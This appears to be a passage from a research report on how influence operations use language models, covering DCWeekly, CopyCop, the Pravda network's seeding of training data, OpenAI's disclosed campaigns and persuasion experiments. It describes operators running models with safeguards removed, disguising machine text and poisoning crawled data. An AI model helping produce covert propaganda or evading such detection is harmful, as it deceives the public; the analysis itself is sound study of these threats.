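The survey almost certainly tested DCWeekly's filler articles, not the invented stories that the operation existed to spread. Wack and colleagues count over a dozen of these stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, and describe them as "carefully crafted". One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. That puts it in Category 5 of Nimmo's Breakout Scale. The thousands of filler articles made the site look like a real newspaper to anyone who followed a link to one of the invented stories.

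### What the model replaced at DCWeekly

At DCWeekly, the model replaced copying and pasting. The people who wrote the copied articles worked for other outlets and lost no income from DCWeekly, which had never paid them. Whoever pasted the articles may have had less to do, but that was clerical work rather than writing.

Musser's cost formula would not have predicted DCWeekly's switch from copying articles to rewriting them with a model, because copying already cost almost nothing and adding a model slightly raised the cost of each article. The operators must have wanted something that copying could not give them, such as their own slant, translations from Russian, or wording that a search engine would not trace to another site. Untraceable wording was valuable to a covert operation, since plagiarism had helped expose the Inside Syria Media Center's invented journalists a few years earlier.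 Using a model removed that clue, but the leaked instructions were a new one.

It is also unclear why a language model would raise output, since a simple script can copy articles faster than a model can rewrite them. The operators may have run short of articles to copy. The hyperpartisan sites they relied on published a limited number of stories each day, and rewriting let them draw on much larger outlets. They may also have automated the whole process in September, including the choice of articles, which would have raised output even without the rewriting.

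The timing is not conclusive because output had dropped sharply for two months before the switch, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison period. If a site published 100 articles a day in spring, 40 in August and 240 in October, its output would be six times the August level but only 2.4 times the spring level. Wack and colleagues used the busier period, which gives the more cautious figure. They also found a statistically significant jump using regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a sudden change on a particular date.

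But a jump on that date shows the effect of AI only if nothing else changed at the same time. The operators chose when to switch, and they may have spent the two quiet months building a new system, perhaps with a new budget or extra staff. A comparable site that kept copying articles through the autumn would help to separate these explanations, but the study covers only DCWeekly. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other internal changes may have contributed. It is safest to conclude only that a relaunch that included AI raised output. AI alone may account for anything from a little of the increase to all of it.

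### CopyCop's stock of unused sites

The BBC report did not stop the operation for long. Within months, new sites using the same methods were posing as newspapers from other American cities. Researchers call the network CopyCop or Storm-1516. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, attributes to it more than 300 websites created in 2025, which mostly pose as local news outlets in Germany, France and the United States. NewsGuard linked 358 of the 3,006 content farms it had counted by March 2026, about one in eight, to Storm-1516.

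According to Recorded Future, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence. As at DCWeekly, a model rewrites other outlets' news as filler, while people probably prepare the key stories, which come with forged documents, deepfakes or interviews with fake whistleblowers. One video showed a supposed Mexican cartel member claiming that Ukraine was selling American weapons.

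Most of the sites are held in reserve. On 29 January 2025 the operators registered 35 domains for American readers. By the time of the September report, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were publishing rewritten news. An operator can keep such sites running until it needs an unused one, and a site with months of articles looks more trustworthy than a new one.

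The main economic benefit of cheap text to the network may be that it can keep replacement sites ready. A single fake newspaper was never very expensive to fill, since operators could copy articles. But investigators can trace copied articles, and once they expose a site, the operators have to start again. With a stock of sites that have original wording, the operators lose less each time one is exposed. That stock could be valuable even if no one ever reads the filler.

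Few people seem to read CopyCop's AI-written articles. In June 2024, Recorded Future (2024) found that those on the network's new sites had spread little on social media. It expected the operators to add "likely human-crafted" stories with videos before the American election. The stories that do spread depend on pro-Russian influencers, who also share articles from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a closely connected Russian organisation. In one of the foundation's campaigns, two of these influencers posted links to the same article, with identical wording, within 20 minutes of each other.

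The line between AI-written filler and human-written stories has become less clear. In June 2025 a CopyCop site called Silver City News published an "exclusive" about supposedly leaked NATO intelligence on a coming Russian attack. The article ended with a model-generated note describing the text as a rewrite meant to summarise the original while keeping its key details. The model had therefore reworded a text that someone supplied. This looks like AI assisting a writer rather than replacing one, although the original could also have been machine-written.

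Icard, Vuichard and colleagues had earlier found evidence that CopyCop runs Llama 3. Recorded Future concludes that the operators probably use versions whose safeguards other developers have removed, on servers that Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to fund. Secrecy may have been one motive for this setup, but Dougan gave another at a Moscow round table in January 2025, where he complained that existing models had a Western bias and were not very good at amplifying Russian news. He had also asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain them on.

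The private models made mistakes that a better model might have avoided. On one site, the system published as an article a model's reply that its input was unclear and that it needed more context. Removing safeguards can make a model worse at following instructions. In Musser's terms, the operators accepted a lower usable rate in exchange for a model that would write what they wanted, and then skipped the review that would have caught the failures. Such failures mattered little in filler, but the note on the NATO story risked exposing something they had put more work into.

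### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, has the highest known output of any Russian-linked network but does not need a model to write articles. It consists of more than 150 websites run by TigerWeb, a company based in Crimea. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence campaigns, reports in *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) that the network automatically republishes material from Russian state media and Telegram channels and translates it into more than 80 languages. Its five largest sources in March 2026 were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT.

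Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) cites a NewsGuard study that found the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That is almost 10,000 a day, roughly a hundred times DCWeekly's average in 2023. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, says the network was first identified in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and cites NewsGuard's finding that most of the sites produce no original content. Large language models may have improved the translations since then, but the volume comes from automatic reposting.

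Translation is the only task the network might otherwise have paid people to do. At $5 an article, translating everything it published in 2024 would have cost $18 million. Probably no one would have paid that to reach the small audiences described below, so most of the machine translations add to the volume of material rather than replacing human work. Translators at RT or Sputnik, the state outlets with their own foreign-language editions, may once have done some of this work, but there is no evidence that they lost it to this network.

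On 3 February 2026, 20 Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels repeated a claim from one short article, in languages including French, English, Romanian, Greek and Polish. Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that normally covers entertainment, had reported that Zelensky described the situation at the front as catastrophic in a call with the Belgian prime minister. DFRLab found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that reported the call and concluded that it probably never happened.

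Few people seem to follow the network directly. Re: Russia, an analysis site, cites the American Sunlight Project's finding that the network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 subscribers each, or fewer than 3,000 in total. The network's X accounts averaged 23 followers. Its websites have no search function, and scrolling often doesn't work. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites are meant for the software that collects web pages for search engines and for training AI models. NewsGuard also considers influencing chatbots the network's main goal.

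Both inferences about the goal rest largely on how the sites look and how much they publish. Bad design could also mean that the contractor is paid by volume and nobody checks the sites. The evidence that the text reaches AI developers is better, whatever the operators intended. In April 2026, DFRLab reported finding Pravda articles in Common Crawl, which many developers use for training data, along with signs that language models had absorbed some of them. These findings do not show how often chatbots repeat the claims to users, or whether users believe them.

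If this route works, it weakens the argument that distribution will keep disinformation expensive. A propagandist who wants to reach people on Facebook needs accounts, followers or advertisements, while crawlers collect web pages for free. Manach says that two of the largest French news publishers now use the same route, selling companies articles designed to get their brands mentioned by chatbots.

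It would also give the Pravda network a reason to start generating text. AI developers commonly remove duplicate pages before training, so 20 differently worded articles about the Zelensky call would be more likely to survive than 20 copies of one article. Translation already provides some of that variety. As of spring 2026, DFRLab still described the network as translating and reposting.

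## Influence campaigns disclosed by AI companies and platforms

AI companies can see what the operators of a propaganda site asked their models to do. The site's archive rarely shows this, although the leaked notes on DCWeekly did. When OpenAI bans a group of accounts for running an influence operation, its investigators can read the prompts and search the web for the text that ChatGPT returned. The company has published some of these investigations since February 2024.

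The early cases mostly fit the claim. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), the operators mainly generated text such as social media posts and comments, and none of the operations scored above 2 on the six-step Breakout Scale. By October 2026, OpenAI had also found operators using ChatGPT for long articles, translation and office paperwork, and had rated one operation a 5.

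### Cases by type of text

The first cases in the table below come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) and an October update with the same title. In 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October). OpenAI named most of the campaigns.

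| Campaign and origin | Text the model wrote | Other material | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035, Iran | Tweets, about a dozen at a time | Profile pictures copied from other websites | 1 |
| Tech and Tariffs, China | Short comments in bulk, some articles | Linked accounts' posts about stolen ChatGPT data | 1 |
| Data Center Bandwagon, China | Short comments | Links to real news stories | Not rated |
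| High Five, Philippines | Comments of up to ten words, sales pitches | TikTok videos of unknown origin | 2 |
| Nine-emdash Line, China | Social media posts | A video that seemed to show the Philippine president taking drugs | 2 |
| Stop News, Russia | Text for fake news sites, video scripts | A newsreader made with another AI tool | 2 |
| Sneer Review, China | Short comments in bulk, a few longer posts | TikTok videos of unknown origin | Low 3, if the engagement was real |
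| Burke Institute, Russia | Promotional posts and replies | Academic articles, mostly copied | Low 3 |
| Fish Food, Russia | Posts and batches of comments | Other posts by the same accounts | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone, several countries | Short articles, translations, comments | Russian originals of the translated articles | Low 4 |
| No Bell, Russia | Long articles, social media posts | A manager's edits and feedback | Low 4 |
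| Dark Clark, Russia | Mostly reports to superiors | Research by local staff | 5 |

The June 2025 report also put three smaller campaigns in Category 2: Uncle Spam, VAGue Focus and Helgoland Bite. All three mainly posted on social media.

### Comments in bulk

The two Chinese campaigns from June 2026 come closest to the original forecast. In Tech and Tariffs, the operators often asked ChatGPT for a set number of colloquial comments with a short character limit. The comments criticised American tariffs and technology policy. One operator called the accounts that posted them a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. The operators also told ChatGPT to draw cartoons of President Trump but to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping.

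The Data Center Bandwagon operators wrote short comments blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills and posted them on X next to links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Such a contractor would keep any money it saved on writing.

Neither campaign seems to have gained much genuine engagement. OpenAI placed Tech and Tariffs in Category 1 because the activity stayed on X and most posts drew little or no response. It did not give Data Center Bandwagon a separate rating.

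The High Five campaign shows that posting comments in bulk can achieve little. OpenAI linked it to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, which used ChatGPT to analyse posts about Philippine politics, suggest themes for replies and write the replies in bulk. The company posted several hundred comments under one news report on Facebook, apparently to swamp the discussion. The report received about 23,000 comments, so even 500 from the campaign would have been only about 2% of them. None of the campaign's comments that OpenAI found had ten or more likes, replies or shares.

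A small discussion is easier to dominate. The Sneer Review operators posted a TikTok video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw them generate 220 comments about it, and the video displayed 199, so the operators probably wrote most of the visible discussion themselves. The generated comments gave the video the appearance of an audience without attracting a real one.

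Displacement is most plausible in these cases because governments and marketing firms have long paid people to write such comments. But OpenAI's reports do not show whether any of the operators cut staff or had previously copied their comments. High Five's comments may also have been additional output rather than a replacement for human writing, since few clients would pay a person to write hundreds of ten-word replies that nobody reads.

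### The Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel, with Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its supposed experts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were promoting the institute. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts that linked to the institute's articles, and replies asking real writers on Substack to follow its channel.

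ChatGPT did not write the articles. OpenAI checked 36 that the website associated with its experts and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. They sometimes changed the author, for example crediting a study of migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that some of the listed researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as its experts.

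This division of work fits the claim, since the model wrote the cheap, unsigned posts and real scholars wrote the skilled text. But the institute did not pay those scholars, so replacing them with a model would have saved no wages. Copying a published paper is free, and an editor has already checked the text. A copied paper can expose an operation, just as copied news once did, but the operators evidently accepted that risk.

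The site also published reports ranking countries by "sovereignty", which praised Russia and attacked Western governments. No existing paper would have contained these reports, so they must have been newly written. OpenAI found that its models had not written them, and some of the site's text looked like a machine translation from a Slavic language. Another company's model could have written or translated the reports. If so, the apparent split between machine-written posts and human-written articles would only reflect which text came from OpenAI's models.

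### Articles by invented experts

In the No Bell campaign, a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia generated social media posts and long commentary articles about African politics. The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user said this article was meant to antagonise President Trump's team.

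African news websites published many of the campaign's articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no trace of Godsin in Norway's research database or the university's library. Godsin's photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

The user's manager sent instructions in Russian, including edits and detailed feedback on some of the articles. The operation has a reason to check its articles because a news site can reject them, whereas an operator can post comments without anyone's approval. But the checks were uneven. One article on a Ghanaian site was garbled where its em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, had been deleted.

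The Trolling Stone operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its operators worked from at least three countries, including Pakistan, where the activity was connected to a for-hire group. They used ChatGPT to write news items of three or four paragraphs for Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and to translate articles about the case from Russian. They then generated comments under their own articles. They also posted complaints under *Rolling Stone* Argentina's posts about music, because the magazine had published an article critical of Rudnev. Several regional news sites in Argentina published some of the operation's articles.

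Both cases are evidence against a simple version of the claim, that models take over comments first and articles much later. They are weaker evidence against the accountability argument, because Dr Godsin, like the Inside Syria Media Center's journalists, is invented and has no career to lose. The news sites were accountable for what they printed but apparently didn't check whether the author existed.

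The dates of disclosed campaigns do not clearly show that operators used AI for comments before articles. DCWeekly's operators were using a model to rewrite news in September 2023, before OpenAI began publishing its threat reports. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described a Chinese actor that had planted long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets, which OpenAI had not seen a Chinese operation do before. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a more recent Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, that placed almost 100 articles under false names.

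### What the Breakout ratings can show

Trolling Stone, No Bell and Dark Clark all placed stories in news outlets, and they have the three highest ratings of the 14 rated campaigns. If placing stories made no difference to the rating, the chance of these three ranking highest would be about 1 in 364.

However, the comparison is partly circular, because Category 4 is defined by mainstream media repeating an operation's material. A single article on a news site can therefore put a campaign in Category 4, even if hardly anyone reads it, while a comment campaign gets there only if a journalist picks it up. Fish Food stayed in Category 3 although many of the accounts that posted its text had tens of thousands of followers. OpenAI gave no readership figures for the articles from No Bell or Trolling Stone, so they may have had fewer readers than Fish Food's posts.

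Comparing articles and posts from the same campaign avoids some of this problem. No Bell and Trolling Stone also used social media, where they did badly. Trolling Stone's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions. No Bell's most popular Page had about 3,000 followers. The same operators used the same model for both kinds of text, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain why the articles did better. A more likely reason is that the news sites already had readers.

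The operators of Stop News used ChatGPT to write text for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, but they had to find their own audience. The African site's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025. Formatting text as news does not seem to help much unless an established outlet publishes it.

OpenAI's revision of the Stop News rating also shows how uncertain these ratings are. OpenAI first placed the campaign in Category 3 because several British websites appeared to be its partners. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2. A similar discovery could lower Trolling Stone's rating, because OpenAI could not confirm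 how the Argentine sites had received and accepted the articles.

Ben Nimmo, who designed the Breakout Scale, co-authored OpenAI's reports of June and October 2025. That probably makes the ratings more consistent, but nobody independent has assigned them. The ratings cannot show that machine-written articles persuade more people than machine-written comments, because only three campaigns are at the top and there are no readership figures. They give some support to the view that distribution matters more than the amount of text.

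### Dark Clark's human researchers

Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has placed in Category 5, but ChatGPT seems to have written little of what the public read. The operators worked from Russia and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they impersonated government officials, planted invented stories in real news outlets and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

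They also ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented person called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published material was original research by people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation.

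Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency hired unwitting freelancers in much the same way before language models could write articles. The model had not displaced the local researchers at Dark Clark by 2026, even though current models can write a competent research summary for a few cents. Perhaps the operators employed them because a real person can meet people, has a genuine history online and makes the front organisation more believable.

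ChatGPT helped produce forged "leaked" documents. A forgery has to look authentic to a journalist, so the operators had more reason to check it than to check a troll comment. A forgery is also persuasive text that nobody takes responsibility for, but an operation needs only a few, so automating them would save little on wages.

### Translation, disguise and paperwork

Translation appears in many of the disclosures. In Trolling Stone, the user in Pakistan prompted ChatGPT in English and most of the others prompted in Russian, but the operation published in Argentinian Spanish. A client would once have needed writers who knew that dialect. With a model, the client can hire whoever runs fake accounts most cheaply. This is consistent with the GPT-3 paper's expectation that operators were short of good writers. If local writers lost work as a result, a model and cheaper staff abroad together replaced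 them.

The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but this worked only for text they ran through the model. A linked Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet offered readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". An article on the institute's website called Germany's governing parties the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for traffic light.

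Other operators tried to disguise their use of AI. The user behind No Bell asked for text without em-dashes, written in the style of a human journalist. Trolling Stone published at least one article almost exactly as ChatGPT had written it, but without the dashes. Removing dashes takes seconds, so looking for well-known signs of AI writing is a poor way to find such campaigns.

Much of the text in these cases was not meant for the public. Sneer Review's operators used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own operation, and Data Center Bandwagon's operators used it to write and edit work reports. Comm&Sense generated sales pitches for High Five. An account linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what it called "cyber special operations". Dark Clark's operators used the model mainly for reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did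 not see them using it to write campaign content.

An operator knows what the team did that month and can check a draft report in a few minutes, which helps explain why operators use models to write reports. But operators must answer to a superior for their reports, unlike troll comments, for which nobody is accountable. If reports are a common use of models, accountability does not fully explain what operators automate first.

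The reports also include operators' claims about their own results, which they have good reason to exaggerate. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes operators telling their superiors that news outlets had picked up false stories and, in one case, that a member of the European Parliament had responded. OpenAI looked into the claimed results and found that campaigns placing stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts.

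OpenAI concluded in its October 2025 report that operators were adding AI to their existing workflows instead of building new ones around it. Most of the translation, editing and report-writing is assistance, as defined earlier. The same person probably does the job faster, and perhaps in a language they could not have used before.

Several operators are also ordinary marketing businesses. Comm&Sense generated commercial material as well as political comments, and Stop News appeared to be the work of a marketing company that also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed gambling. A company that already uses a model for commercial clients can use it for propaganda without further investment, so these firms could start generating propaganda with AI early even if they save very little on each troll comment.

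### The 2026 US midterm elections

The most prominent disclosures before the American elections on 3 November 2026 concerned video. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) describes an online campaign that used faked celebrity videos against Democratic candidates and that US intelligence attributed to Russia. Without AI, these videos would have required actors or impersonators, so they provide little evidence about the displacement of writers.

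*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reports that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing tactics from earlier elections. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) describes fears that foreign operators would use ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large campaigns against the midterms. In mid-October it was unclear whether they were doing so. Planning also falls outside the comparison between comments and articles, because it replaces a strategist's work, if it replaces anyone's.

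A false claim can reach a wider audience without many fake accounts if AI chatbots repeat it. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims. The Pravda network may be trying to spread claims through chatbots in a similar way, but in this case the chatbots picked up a current story instead of learning it in training.

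The public may have heard about fewer of these campaigns than in earlier elections. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the federal government was cooperating less with states and technology companies before the vote. Outsiders depend heavily on what the companies publish. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) draws on threat reports from the companies and independent monitors. These reports offer only a glimpse of what foreign operators do.

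### The selection problem

An operation appears in OpenAI's reports only if its staff use OpenAI's models, the company catches them, and the company publishes the case. Each of these conditions can make the mix of comments and articles in the reports differ from the mix that influence operations produce overall.

Many operators use models other than OpenAI's. CopyCop, which publishes more machine-written articles than any campaign in the table is known to have published, appears to run Llama 3 on its own servers, where OpenAI can't observe it. The Chinese "cyber special operations" also relied on locally run models. Some operators combine several companies' products. The user behind No Bell, for example, had ChatGPT write image prompts for Google's Gemini. In another case, Anthropic and OpenAI had each seen only part of one actor's work. Anthropic exposed an influence-for-hire operation in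 2025, and OpenAI then linked it to the actor behind A2Z, a campaign OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

Suppose 100 operations use models to write comments and another 100 use them to write articles. If a quarter of each group uses ChatGPT, OpenAI could find at most 25 of each. Bulk commenting involves many requests and fake accounts, so suppose OpenAI catches 40% of the comment campaigns that use ChatGPT but only 8% of the article campaigns that do. It would then disclose ten comment campaigns and two article campaigns, although the two kinds were equally common.

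The way investigators found No Bell suggests that such a bias exists. OpenAI began its investigation after a tip from Meta, which later removed the operation's Facebook Pages. If the user had written only the Godsin articles, Meta would have had no Pages to notice. Investigators also found Uncle Spam through a tip from Meta. Companies that run social networks are good at finding fake accounts, so operations that work mainly through news editors are probably under-represented.

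Other biases make article campaigns look more common and more successful than they are. Articles are easier to match to a model's output because they can stay online for years, while platforms delete fake accounts and their comments. If editors rejected all of an operator's articles, there would be nothing to find on news sites, so the disclosed article campaigns are likely to be more successful than average.

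OpenAI also has an interest in which cases it publishes. Its June 2026 report covered campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself, and described data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership. The evidence for the campaigns may be sound, but OpenAI needs those data centres and so had more reason than most to write about them. In October 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its account of Chinese government users drew on selected cases and was a "limited snapshot" of how they used AI.

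Even a complete set of cases would not show how much the operators depend on a model. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind Nine-emdash Line, part of the campaign's network on X kept running. STORM-2035's operators returned after an earlier ban, and High Five's operators tried to return several times. This fits Musser's estimate that a ban adds only an hour or two to an operator's work. A campaign can also disappear from OpenAI's records while it continues with another model or with human writers.

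### Comparing posts from 2016 and 2024

Researchers can try to avoid relying on the cases companies choose to disclose by studying posts directly. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compares posts on X from about seven hours on the day of a US presidential debate in 2016 and in 2024. It found that the share of original posts rose from 59% to 93%, while retweets fell from 40% to almost nothing. Posts on the same subject also became much less alike.

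To measure that last change, Cho and Yoon grouped posts by meaning and calculated the Jaccard similarity of their wording:

J = number of words two posts share / number of different words in both posts together

J is the proportion of the distinct words in two posts that appear in both, so identical posts score 1. "Swift endorses Harris after debate" and "Harris wins Swift endorsement after debate" share four of seven distinct words and score 0.57. The average J fell from 0.99 in 2016 to 0.27 in 2024. We would expect this drop if operators had stopped copying posts and started having a model reword them, and Cho and Yoon describe the pattern as consistent with generative AI.

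But the two sets of posts come from different kinds of people. The 1,063 posts from 2016 came from accounts that investigators had linked to the Internet Research Agency. The 132,923 posts from 2024 came from a general collection about the election, which includes ordinary voters and news outlets. One of the paper's examples carries the hashtag of 7NEWS, an Australian broadcaster. People who write independently about the same news will use different words, so the comparison would show a fall in similarity even if no operation had used AI.

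The researchers' data collection method probably explains much of the rest. Retweets made up 0.01% of the 2024 posts, which suggests the method missed most of them. The near-identical groups from 2016 consisted largely of retweets, so leaving retweets out would by itself make the score much lower.

Cho and Yoon also found that 91% of the 2016 posts appeared in the same second as another post, compared with 8% in 2024. However, they had randomly sampled 1,063 of the 2024 posts, fewer than one in a hundred, to match the size of the 2016 set. If 26 posts had appeared in the same second, the sample would have contained 0.2 of them on average. Sampling would therefore remove most same-second matches whether or not anyone had coordinated the posts.

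Cho and Yoon caution that they cannot show AI caused the changes, and that differences in data collection may have skewed the results. They still interpret the 2024 posts as the work of a coordinated network, though the data do not establish this. A fairer test would compare the 2016 troll posts with posts from an operation that investigators have since identified, such as the X accounts in Tech and Tariffs, and would treat retweets the same way in both.

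## Experiments on persuasion and simulated campaigns

Disclosures show what operators published, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to read human-written propaganda, a model's version or neither. The results can also help explain the order of displacement. If models could write convincing comments but not convincing articles, that difference alone would explain why operators automated comments first.

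### GPT-3 and real propaganda articles

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran such a test in December 2021 for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert, probably state-backed campaigns in Russia and Iran. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic, working from a short excerpt and examples of similar propaganda. The researchers discarded only outputs that were too long or too short.

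Each of the 8,221 American participants first rated the main claims on four of the six topics without reading anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims. One of the claims in the study was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
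| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without the articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

Without any human help, GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the originals. A person who read all 18 articles found two that did not make the intended claim. Removing those two closed most of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Editing the prompt had a similar effect.

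The 52.7% figure is less reliable, because the researchers identified the "best" articles from the survey results. If three articles would each persuade 46% of readers, and each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest estimate would be about 48% on average, by luck alone. The originals had no such advantage, since there was only one for each topic. A propagandist would also have to pick the best article without a survey.

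Sixteen of the 18 articles made their point, a usable rate of 89%. That is far above the roughly 25% a model needs to break even under Musser's formula. But 89% is a generous estimate, because at least three of the 18 persuaded significantly fewer readers than the originals did. The originals were also a low standard for comparison, since only 52% of readers thought they were well written and 39% found them trustworthy.

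Even so, a model from 2020 could write short propaganda articles that were about as persuasive as real ones, and the later survey of DCWeekly's rewritten articles had a similar result. An operator who automated comments but kept paying people to write articles like these would need a reason other than the model's limits. The experiment didn't test investigative reporting or the long articles GPT-3 struggled with.

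### Persuasion in conversation

In newer experiments, people converse with a model that tries to persuade them. The largest is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with the model for about nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

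A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41% advantage. This implies that the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. With GPT-4.5, a conversation was 52% more persuasive than a message.

Models persuaded people most when their replies made many checkable claims, and those replies tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate.

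False claims did not seem to make the model more persuasive. When the researchers told it to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

This gives an unaccountable operator an advantage. A political party texting voters under its own name would want someone to check 22 claims before sending them, which would stall the conversation, while a fake account can send them immediately. The people it talks to may not notice false claims, either. In a later experiment by many of the same researchers, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

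Giving the model information about the person it was talking to made it less than half a point more persuasive, a much smaller effect than many people had feared. Extra training for persuasion added more, raising one small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. An operator therefore does not need a leading company's model or permission.

### Models against expert persuaders

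The later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with people who persuade for a living or in competition. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most groups, the human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters also helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table gives the average change in opinion, in points out of 100.

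| Human persuaders | Base pay per hour | Change produced by humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the models' lead over the debaters seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' pace and length, the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Real operators might do somewhat better than the debaters, since the experiment stopped people from pasting in prepared answers.

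Five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The models also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, but about four and a half months later neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

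An influence operation may want to change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. In their second study, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people information was the best way to change their opinions but the least effective of eight approaches for getting signatures.

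The researchers found no correlation between a model's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An operation that wants sympathisers to join street protests may therefore learn little from experiments that measure agreement, including the one with GPT-3.

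### What a conversation costs

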